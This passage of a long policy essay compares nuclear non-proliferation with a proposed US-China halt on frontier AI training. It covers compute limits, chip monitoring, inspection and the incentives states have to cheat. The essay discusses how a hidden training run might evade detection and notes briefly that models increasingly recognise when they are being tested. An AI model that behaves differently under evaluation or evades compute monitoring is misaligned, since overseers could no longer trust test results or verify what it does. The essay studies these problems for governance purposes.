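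This is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected, in which nations own the plants and outsiders inspect them. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors for the whole world, about as many as the consultants thought one diffusion plant would need. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the board reports the matter to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

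After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret enrichment programme, some of it close to buildings they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that choose to accept it.

The NPT does not require its members to make private nuclear weapons work a crime. The Security Council filled that gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials, police their borders and control exports. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties also bind states that never signed the NPT.

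The resolution shows that the Security Council can require almost every state to pass laws without years of ratification, provided that no permanent member vetoes the decision. The resolution has no comparable means of making states comply. Its committee collects their reports and arranges help, but does not prosecute anyone or punish governments that fail to enforce their laws. The duty to prosecute covers only non-state actors, defined as those acting without a state's lawful authority, so it does not apply to a government's own weapons engineers.

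### How well has policing worked?

Police and customs officers have dealt with many cases of missing radioactive material, most of them minor. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that states told the agency's database of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Only 359 of them, nearly 8%, were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. In another 24% the intent was unclear, which according to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* means that the state's report contained too little information to decide.

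Only about 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Many of the others involved radioactive sources used in hospitals and factories. Seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon have mostly involved grams, and the last seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994. States reported 147 incidents in 2024, of which three were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025).

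Radioactive material is most vulnerable to theft during transport. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that there have been 730 thefts or attempted thefts since 1993, and that nearly 70% of thefts in the past decade took place during authorised transport. According to Physics Today, the stolen material is still missing in more than half of the transport cases.

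These figures are fairly reassuring about amateurs, who make up most of the known traffickers. They are weaker evidence about competent traffickers, because the database contains only what governments notice and choose to report, and the IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever built a nuclear weapon.

The most serious private trade in nuclear technology was in machines and designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco in the early 1970s and took designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, back to Pakistan. He led Pakistan's enrichment programme and later, with a network of suppliers in Europe, Asia and Africa, sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

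The police had opportunities to stop Khan much earlier. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan because it wanted to watch him. Khan's network had been selling to foreign governments for well over a decade by October 2003, when American, British, German and Italian authorities had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

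Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and he spent about five years under house arrest. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. His associates did not do much worse:

| Person | Country of the proceedings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years in prison (2008) |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months (2012), already served before trial |
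| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months (2012), already served before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended (2012) |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years, suspended (2007) |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 13 years, suspended (2008) |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Malaysia | Four years' detention without trial, released in 2008 |

The Tinners had also worked for the CIA, and the Swiss government destroyed many of the files in their case before the trial. Prosecutors elsewhere had to show that people in several countries knew what apparently ordinary machine parts were for. The interdiction probably achieved more than all the sentences together, and it came from intelligence work and a shipowner's cooperation.

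Police could do little to stop governments from building nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China tested bombs before the NPT existed. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined it and acquired weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined in 1991. North Korea joined the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a device in 2006. Other governments responded to such programmes with sanctions and, in Iraq and Iran, with sabotage and air strikes.

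Nine states are now known or believed to have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The non-proliferation system may be part of the reason there are fewer, but so may the cost of a bomb and US protection of its allies. Of the roughly 190 states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only North Korea built a bomb while under a promise not to.

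### Chips and fissile material

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would treat AI chips much as the 1946 plan treated uranium. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An unregistered cluster would then be illegal whatever its owner's purpose, just as any mine outside the Authority would have been.

Bomb material and AI chips are both scarce. Uranium is fairly common in the earth's crust, but turning it into bomb material takes large, complex plants. AI chips are scarce because so few companies can make them. An AI authority would still start from a worse position than a nuclear authority would have in 1946, when the US government owned practically all the world's separated bomb material, because millions of AI chips already belong to companies, universities and governments.

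The amount of material or hardware a violator needs is also less stable for AI. Nuclear physics sets a rough minimum for a bomb, and better engineering lowers it only so far. For a given level of AI capability, the number of chips needed falls as researchers find better algorithms. The consultants of 1946 thought they could build a control system on "firm anchor points" in science, but AI has no known equivalent of the critical mass. If the hardware for a dangerous model shrank to a few ordinary computers, police would face the problem the consultants feared when they imagined bombs made from clay.

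Unauthorised AI development is harder to detect than the size of today's large data centres suggests. The uranium enrichment plants of 1946 were also enormous and used vast amounts of power, but Barnard and colleagues rightly warned that enrichment need not always require such plants. Centrifuges need far less space and electricity than diffusion plants, which is partly why Khan's customers wanted them. Nuclear work does leave physical traces, and inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium by wiping surfaces long after the machines have gone. But a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and once the owner has deleted the logs, an inspector may have nothing to find.

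Dual use is probably a greater problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear reactor can produce both electricity and material for bombs, but highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. The same AI chip can train a forbidden model and run a permitted one. Scher and colleagues therefore want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that distinguish training from inference, and inspectors to have continuous physical access until such mechanisms exist. The idea resembles the 1946 plan to denature nuclear fuel so that it could be distributed safely. Baruch warned even then that the public overestimated denaturing, and the United States later tested a bomb made with the kind of plutonium that the planners had hoped would be unsuitable. Mechanisms on chips could also prove less effective than hoped.

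The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails most clearly because a trained model can be copied. If a thief takes five kilograms of plutonium, an accountant can notice that it is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Nuclear knowledge is also easy to copy. Khan's network gave Libya a warhead design, but the design was useless without fissile material. A trained model is closer to a finished weapon than to a design. Whoever obtains a copy needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

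The time available to the authorities also differs. Baruch thought they might have 12 months after a plant was seized. The IAEA assumes that a state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form could turn it into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, so a useful warning has to come earlier. Early warning is needed for AI as well. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in less than four days if the work were split perfectly among them. Collecting that many chips, and finding a building and electricity for them, would take months, so an authority would do best to make the unregistered cluster itself an offence and look for it before training starts.

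The point at which harm begins is also less clear for AI. After Hiroshima, everyone understood what an atomic bomb did. A model that exceeds a training limit may turn out to be harmless, or its dangers may appear only after months of use. A judge might see little reason for a long sentence if the defendant's model had hurt nobody. American nuclear law avoids this problem by punishing possession of nuclear material, and an AI law could similarly punish the training run itself. But Congress passed the nuclear law a year after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

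### How far does the analogy hold?

The case for the analogy is that nuclear control worked best where it focused on a physical bottleneck. Governments could not suppress knowledge of nuclear physics, but they could license plants, count material and make unauthorised possession a crime. They have fairly good means of controlling chips in the same way, at least for large training runs. The nuclear system was incomplete, but it still made cheating harder and gave governments more time to react. Similar controls might be enough for a halt in AI development if its purpose were to gain some years for safety research.

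One objection to the comparison is that a US-China halt would require the two leaders in AI to stop their own most advanced work, which the nuclear system never made the leading nuclear powers do. The NPT let those powers keep their weapons and restrained other countries. American and Soviet laboratories designed thousands of new warheads while both governments helped to police the rest of the world. The only serious attempt to impose a halt on the nuclear leaders from the start failed between 1946 and 1949.

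A state monopoly on AI chips would also be extremely expensive. In 1946 a government could own all the bomb material in the country because no industry depended on it, but AI chips now serve banks, hospitals, armies and hundreds of millions of private users. Secrecy by default would be just as hard to copy, because researchers around the world have already published most of the basic methods of AI.

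The analogy is therefore more useful for violations by companies than for violations by the two governments. If Washington and Beijing had already agreed to limit themselves, the nuclear laws would be a good model for controlling companies at home, and Resolution 1540 a good model for getting other countries to control theirs. Neither is a model for reaching that first agreement, or for responding if one of the two governments breaks it.

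## Would a deal between two countries be enough, and would they keep it?

Companies in the United States and China do nearly all frontier training, so a deal between the two governments would cover most of the work that supporters of a halt want to stop. Developers elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up, and longer if other countries joined the deal. Each government would be more likely to keep the deal if it expected to be caught cheating, or if it feared advanced AI more than it wanted it.

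### The two countries' share of frontier AI

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the United States has 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 and China has about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same period, but together they suggest about 12 million H100-equivalents in the United States, fewer than 2 million in China and about 3 million everywhere else.

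China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, attributes China's chip shortage mainly to American and allied controls on the sale of chipmaking equipment.

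The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. However, China Books Review's *Before parity* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, expected Chinese and open-source developers to need six to twelve months to match Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

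Chinese developers may have advanced quickly partly by copying American models. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused them of "distilling" these models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies could catch up quickly during an American pause, but would then have to advance without a better model to learn from.

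### How much time would a deal buy?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would take "likely a couple of years" to catch up. They base both figures on a 2025 comparison of the best models from each country and add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from ASI.

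The second figure could easily be too high or too low. Countries outside the deal would have less to copy once the leaders had stopped, and Washington could refuse to sell them more chips. But they could also hire the engineers whose work the halt had made illegal. Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's data on notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used in frontier training so far. Yet other countries already have some 3 million H100-equivalents, which together could repeat the training of a model such as DeepSeek-V3 many times over. Some of those chips belong to American companies, however, and Washington could tell these companies what to do with them.

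Whether two years is enough depends on how people would use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models already show researchers how training goes wrong. Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short to learn to control ASI, and want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. A two-country deal might therefore last long enough for Amodei's purpose but would almost certainly be too short for theirs.

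### The countries that make the chips

The United States and China could not control the chip supply alone, because both depend on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. An agreement would need these countries' export licences, customs records and factory inspections to track new chips.

Scher and colleagues would use access to AI chips to persuade countries to join. Under Article I of the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new hardware, while members could keep using AI under supervision. The draft also mentions security benefits for members and economic sanctions for states that refuse to join. Most governments would probably find it hard to give up AI chips. The offer would be less attractive to chip-making countries, because they already have access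 to chips and would have to let outsiders monitor their most valuable factories.

Taiwan is a particular problem because Beijing claims the island as part of China and objects to treaties that treat it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent: Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar arrangement for AI. The comparison is limited because China does not run the IAEA, but under the MIRI draft it would jointly head the organisation inspecting TSMC. Taiwan's government might see those inspections as a security threat.

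China's dependence on Taiwanese chips could make Beijing more willing to negotiate. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to a disruption in semiconductor supply. An agreement that secured some supply would therefore be worth something to China, but the draft's first article only permits members to own chips and does not oblige the United States or its allies to sell any.

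### Who would run the agreement?

The MIRI draft places an Executive Council of the United States and China above a Coalition Technical Body, which would employ the experts. The council would set the technical body's budget and appoint its director-general for a four-year term, and the council's members would pay the regular costs. The director-general could tighten a training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

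Scher and colleagues chose a small council so that it could act quickly, but it could also deadlock, because every new decision would need the consent of both members. If they disagreed about a proposed change, the old limits would stay in force. A fixed limit on computation becomes less strict as researchers find better algorithms, so a government that wanted looser limits could get them by refusing to agree to tighter ones.

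The same rule could weaken inspections. Under the draft, the council would have to approve challenge inspections, and consensus seems to mean that China could block an American request to visit a site in China. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues take as their model for these inspections, instead lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The drafters expect both powers to gather intelligence on each other independently, which would help them find a suspicious building but would not give inspectors access to it.

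Either country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A small country might have to comply, but Scher and colleagues recognise that the rule would be difficult to enforce, and mention that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the prospect of sanctions. Enforcing the rule against the United States or China would be harder still. They suggest, among other things, that each country install switches that could permanently disable the other's chips. The switches would make leaving less attractive, but armies, banks and hospitals would then depend on chips that a rival could disable during an unrelated crisis.

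### When would cheating pay?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking an agreement, although all would be better off if everyone kept it. The same idea applies to governments. Inspection and punishment can change the result by making cheating less rewarding.

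The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 60. If it secretly builds a far more capable model while the other side keeps the agreement, the result is worth 100. If the other side catches it in time, it loses the model and suffers sanctions, and the result is worth 20. When the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average

100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 100 − 80*p*.

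This is more than 60 only if *p* is below 50%. Detection here means detection before the training run ends.

The answer changes if the government thinks the technology is dangerous. Suppose it values a successful secret project at only 50, because its scientists might lose control of the model. Restraint then pays even if nobody is looking, since 60 is more than 50. For any value of success *S* above 60, the chance of detection at which cheating stops paying is (*S* − 60) / (*S* − 20):

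| Value of undetected success | Chance of detection needed to make restraint pay |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 80 | 33% |
| 70 | 20% |
| 60 or less | none |

Persuading leaders that ASI is dangerous and improving inspections are therefore partial substitutes. A moderately worried government would need less inspection than one that thought only about winning. This is partly why Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger. They write that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make leaders act.

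The risk of extinction would not necessarily deter a government from cheating. If a secret project had a 90% chance of success, worth 100, and a 10% chance of ending in extinction, which the government counted as zero, the project would be worth 90 on average. The government would cheat unless the chance of detection was at least 43%. The project's value falls to 60 only if the government counts extinction as −300, or three times as bad as success is good. Most people would think extinction far worse than that, but a leader who believed that a rival's victory would also end his country might not.

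The example so far assumes that the rival keeps its promise. Suppose also that a government gets only 10 if it complies while its rival secretly succeeds, and 30 if both cheat. If the chance of detection is 60% and the rival is honest, complying is worth 60 and cheating 52. But if the government thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that its rival is cheating, it does better to cheat too. Good inspections would both deter the rival and reassure a government that had been inclined to comply.

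Real governments do not calculate like this, and no one knows what numbers they would use. The model also leaves out officials who profit from a secret project and companies that cheat without telling their government. Still, it helps to show what Bessent was claiming when he said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). He was treating Chinese cheating as almost certain. If American inspectors could confirm that China was complying, that would answer his argument, though it might not change American policy.

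### Would the United States be giving up its lead?

Many Americans object to a halt because their country is ahead. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic urged tighter chip controls to secure a future in which democracies have a commanding lead by 2028, rather than one in which China's ruling party competes near the frontier. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) had told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping competitors behind, but people outside the company share the concern.

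Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would cede the American lead, but argue that racing to ASI is more dangerous than losing that lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much the lead is worth. He agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in one kind of model would turn into military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and other sources of national power. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI strong enough to make those things irrelevant.

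A halt would probably preserve much of the current American lead, unless the weights of the best American models leaked. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep using models they had already trained. But the training limit is lower than the computation that DeepSeek used in 2024, so Chinese companies could not lawfully train a new model on the scale of the best American ones. The United States would also keep most of the world's chips, and could use them if the agreement collapsed.

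That would make the deal easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing. In the example above, restraint was worth 60 to each side. If restraint left China permanently behind and was worth only 40 to its leaders, the chance of detection would have to rise from 50% to 75% to deter them from cheating. Chinese commentators have noticed the problem. In an editorial on Amodei's proposal, Global Times called it "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to KPBS. China Daily wrote that one of its aims was "to blunt China's AI advance", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

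In return, Washington could, for example, ease its chip controls once inspectors had confirmed that China was complying. Many of the Americans who worry most about losing the lead would oppose this. If China then broke the agreement, it would have more chips to use.

### Can either side be trusted?

American distrust of China often comes from experience with espionage. *Before parity* argues that China's spying, and its planting of cyberweapons in foreign networks for later use, make trust on AI safety hard to build. Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and to take seriously how hard verification is. He has also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

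The usual reply is that the two governments would not need to trust each other if each had its own reasons to comply. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has such a reason, because an AI system that nobody controlled could cause nationwide chaos and threaten the party's rule. Chinese leaders probably believe that they can manage their own companies, so they have most to fear from an American company rushing out a model. On this view, Beijing would want to know how Washington restrains its companies, and might accept limits of its own in exchange.

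MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements suggesting that influential people in China take the danger seriously. In July 2026 Xi said that countries must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who helps lead China's AI safety institute, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people and called for attention to existential risks. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, said in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xiao Qian, of the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, has argued that the two countries should build trust to address existential risks.

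MIRI wants a halt and chose the quotations to show that China might join one. None of them is a promise to stop training. Xi's words are compatible with building frontier models under close supervision, and scholars do not set government policy. The quotations are better evidence that Chinese negotiators would understand the argument for a halt than that they would accept it.

Chinese distrust of the United States gets less attention in American discussions. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in reply to Amodei's essay that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In a post that American analysts took as China's conditions for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove that its rules work on its own companies, and that both countries distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological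 competition. Researchers at Fudan University read an earlier essay by Amodei as a plan for the United States and its allies to form a coalition that would share chip supplies and tighten export controls. Someone who reads American proposals this way could reasonably suspect that a safety treaty was another way to hold China back.

The US record on international agreements would add to these doubts. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. It withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2019, citing Russian violations. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the next president would keep an AI agreement, since China could not easily recover years of lost development.

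The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of CCTV's demand about American companies. According to its report, the Trump administration restricted the release of some Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 but exempted Chinese models with public weights. Several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. But the think tank also describes the administration's system for reviewing models as secret, so foreign officials can take little reassurance from it.

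### What about everybody else?

A two-member council would make decisions for the whole world. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) asks whether other countries can have a say if the United States and China set the pace of development. Xue Lan, another leader of China's AI safety institute, said at the same event as Yi Zeng that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He was speaking about existing agreements, but his criticism fits China's official preference for a UN-led process.

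The details of the MIRI draft make the objection more serious. A university in France or India would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site to carry out a medium-sized training run. Other governments could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But the two council members could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, so a government might join on one set of terms and later be bound by another. Many parliaments would refuse to ratify a treaty like that.

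Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if joining suits their interests, and leave the council's final membership to negotiation. The two founders could admit more members, or invite other countries to join discussions and see sensitive information. Each new member with a veto would make the council more legitimate but slower. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that nearly every country can accept an unequal arrangement if the arrangement offers them enough. An AI agreement would at least bind the two leading countries as well.

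Giving other countries votes on the budget and amendments, but no veto over urgent safety measures, would answer part of the objection. A guaranteed right to use existing models would also answer part of it, and might matter more than a council seat to a country with no realistic prospect of training its own.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Most of the AI industry's recent proposals are milder than the MIRI draft. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", the use of AI systems to build better ones. They asked for preparations, not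 an immediate slowdown, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not specify the tools, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

Amodei's September essay was more specific. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to what its own employees have, so that they could check whether the company followed its safety rules and report incidents. Anthropic promised to take this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

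Amodei's proposal avoids some of the problems of a full halt. Companies could keep making money from new models, and evaluators inside a company might notice dangerous behaviour that a count of FLOP would miss. However, it would be difficult to get China to slow down under an arrangement meant to keep it behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. If China refused, American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead, which may be several months.

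In November, Amodei (2026) discussed principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This brings the plan closer to being enforceable, because authorities cannot prosecute a company for refusing to admit evaluators until a law requires it to admit them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei has to assume good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that assumption is wrong, slowing the race would only delay the disaster.

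Anthropic has also discussed an actual pause. Researchers at Fudan University summarise its position as being that one laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, and that frontier laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. Both the United States and China would therefore have to take part. Such a pause is much closer to the MIRI draft than Amodei's pacing plan is, though nobody has committed to it.

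Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm. They recommend that the government decide in advance how far AI could automate its own development before the risks became severe. Beyond that point, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. They also want the government to fund verification technology that rivals could use without trusting each other, and to extend the American lead, partly to strengthen its position in negotiations. But the lead would give China no reason to sign if Beijing believed that Washington would never trade any of it away.

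The Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes for the September talks: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced the channel and a promise of further dialogue, but no commitment to discuss a slower pace. The shared definition may have been the most useful of the five for a later treaty, which would need clear terms.

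Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their agreement, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, the governments would set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before the largest training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and the full agreement would come into force only in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and, eventually, building ASI.

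By December 2026 the two countries had taken parts of the early steps out of order. They had announced an incident channel, similar to one in the second stage, but had made no joint promise about AI cyberattacks and did not notify each other of training runs. Prior notice of large runs would be a sensible next step, since it would reveal little about how a model works and would not require either country to slow down. It would also give each government a list of declared runs to compare with its own intelligence. An undeclared run would then be evidence of bad faith, even before the countries had agreed on any limits.

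## What would be forbidden, and how would a hidden project be found?

The MIRI draft would ban large training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Foreign satellites could probably detect a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, which could finish a banned run in a few days. A smaller cluster would need weeks or months, but finding it would depend mostly on the host country's police and on insiders willing to talk. Secret research would be even harder to find, especially if AI systems did most of it.

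### The limits on training

The draft sets different limits for new models and for models that already exist:

| Type of training | Size in FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Post-training | 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| Post-training | Above 10^23 | Banned |

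A developer who needed approval would have to report the run before starting it and let the coalition's technical body see the code and data under supervision. The American and Chinese inspectors on site would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

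The lower limit on post-training deals with models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many such models have public weights. Without a separate limit, a company could greatly improve one of these models while staying below 10^24 FLOP. The draft therefore counts any further training of an older model as post-training.

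Chips can do more operations per second if they use less precise numbers. To stop developers from exploiting this, the draft counts the raw number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

Other proposals would allow much more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would each set the limit at 10^27 and require licences from 10^25. A developer would need about 100,000 H100s to train a model with 10^27 FLOP in four months, so a ban at that level would be far easier to police. But it would also permit runs about 300 times as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

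### Why not limit what a model can do?

A limit on capabilities would fit the purpose of the agreement better. It could allow a huge model that only forecasts the weather and forbid a small one that helps people make biological weapons. But nobody could apply such a limit until there was a model to test, and by then a thief could copy its weights.

Testing is also unreliable. A test can show that a model has a capability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

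Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on the tests and confirm that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe secure processors that would run only code both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets. They doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

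A breach of a computation limit is also easier to prove in court, because a prosecutor could estimate the size of a run from computer logs, the number of chips and the electricity bill. But such a limit would forbid some harmless runs and allow some small, dangerous ones.

The MIRI draft uses capability tests as a supplement. The technical body could test models from approved runs and propose tighter limits if the models were more capable than expected. Scher points out that an unexplained improvement could also be a sign of forbidden research.

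### How long would a forbidden run take?

At full speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 10^18 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a million seconds, or just under 12 days. In practice, chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take about 29 days.

| H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full use | Time at 40% use |
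|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | 292 days |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 5 years |

These times would hold only if the chips divided the work perfectly, which gets harder as the number of chips grows. Including cooling and other equipment, a site with 1,000 H100s would draw roughly 1 MW.

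The draft would let private individuals keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered, and few own more than that. Two years is an impractically long time for a training run. The rule counts chips in the same building together even if no cable connects them. It also counts chips in different places together if they share a fast link or work on the same task, so an owner could not avoid registration simply by splitting up a cluster.

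The two-year figure holds only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years at that rate, a developer would need only a ninth as much computation, and 16 chips could match the original run in about 81 days. Some newer but quite uncertain estimates put the rate closer to sixfold a year, which would shorten the run to about 20 days.

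Those runs would still exceed 10^22 FLOP and would be illegal without approval. But if the compute needed for the same result fell threefold each year, it would drop below 10^22 FLOP in about four years. If it fell sixfold each year, that would take about two and a half years. Unless the limits changed, anyone with 16 H100s could then lawfully train such a model in about a week.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several major improvements depends on the scale of training. The average rate may therefore be a poor guide to what a small cluster could do.

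### The ban on research

To keep the limits on training effective, the draft restricts research on four subjects:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI
- methods of spreading a training run over many sites, or of evading the limits in other ways
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. States would have to punish banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Scientists could still use AI to discover drugs, diagnose diseases or model the climate if their work did not make AI more capable in general.

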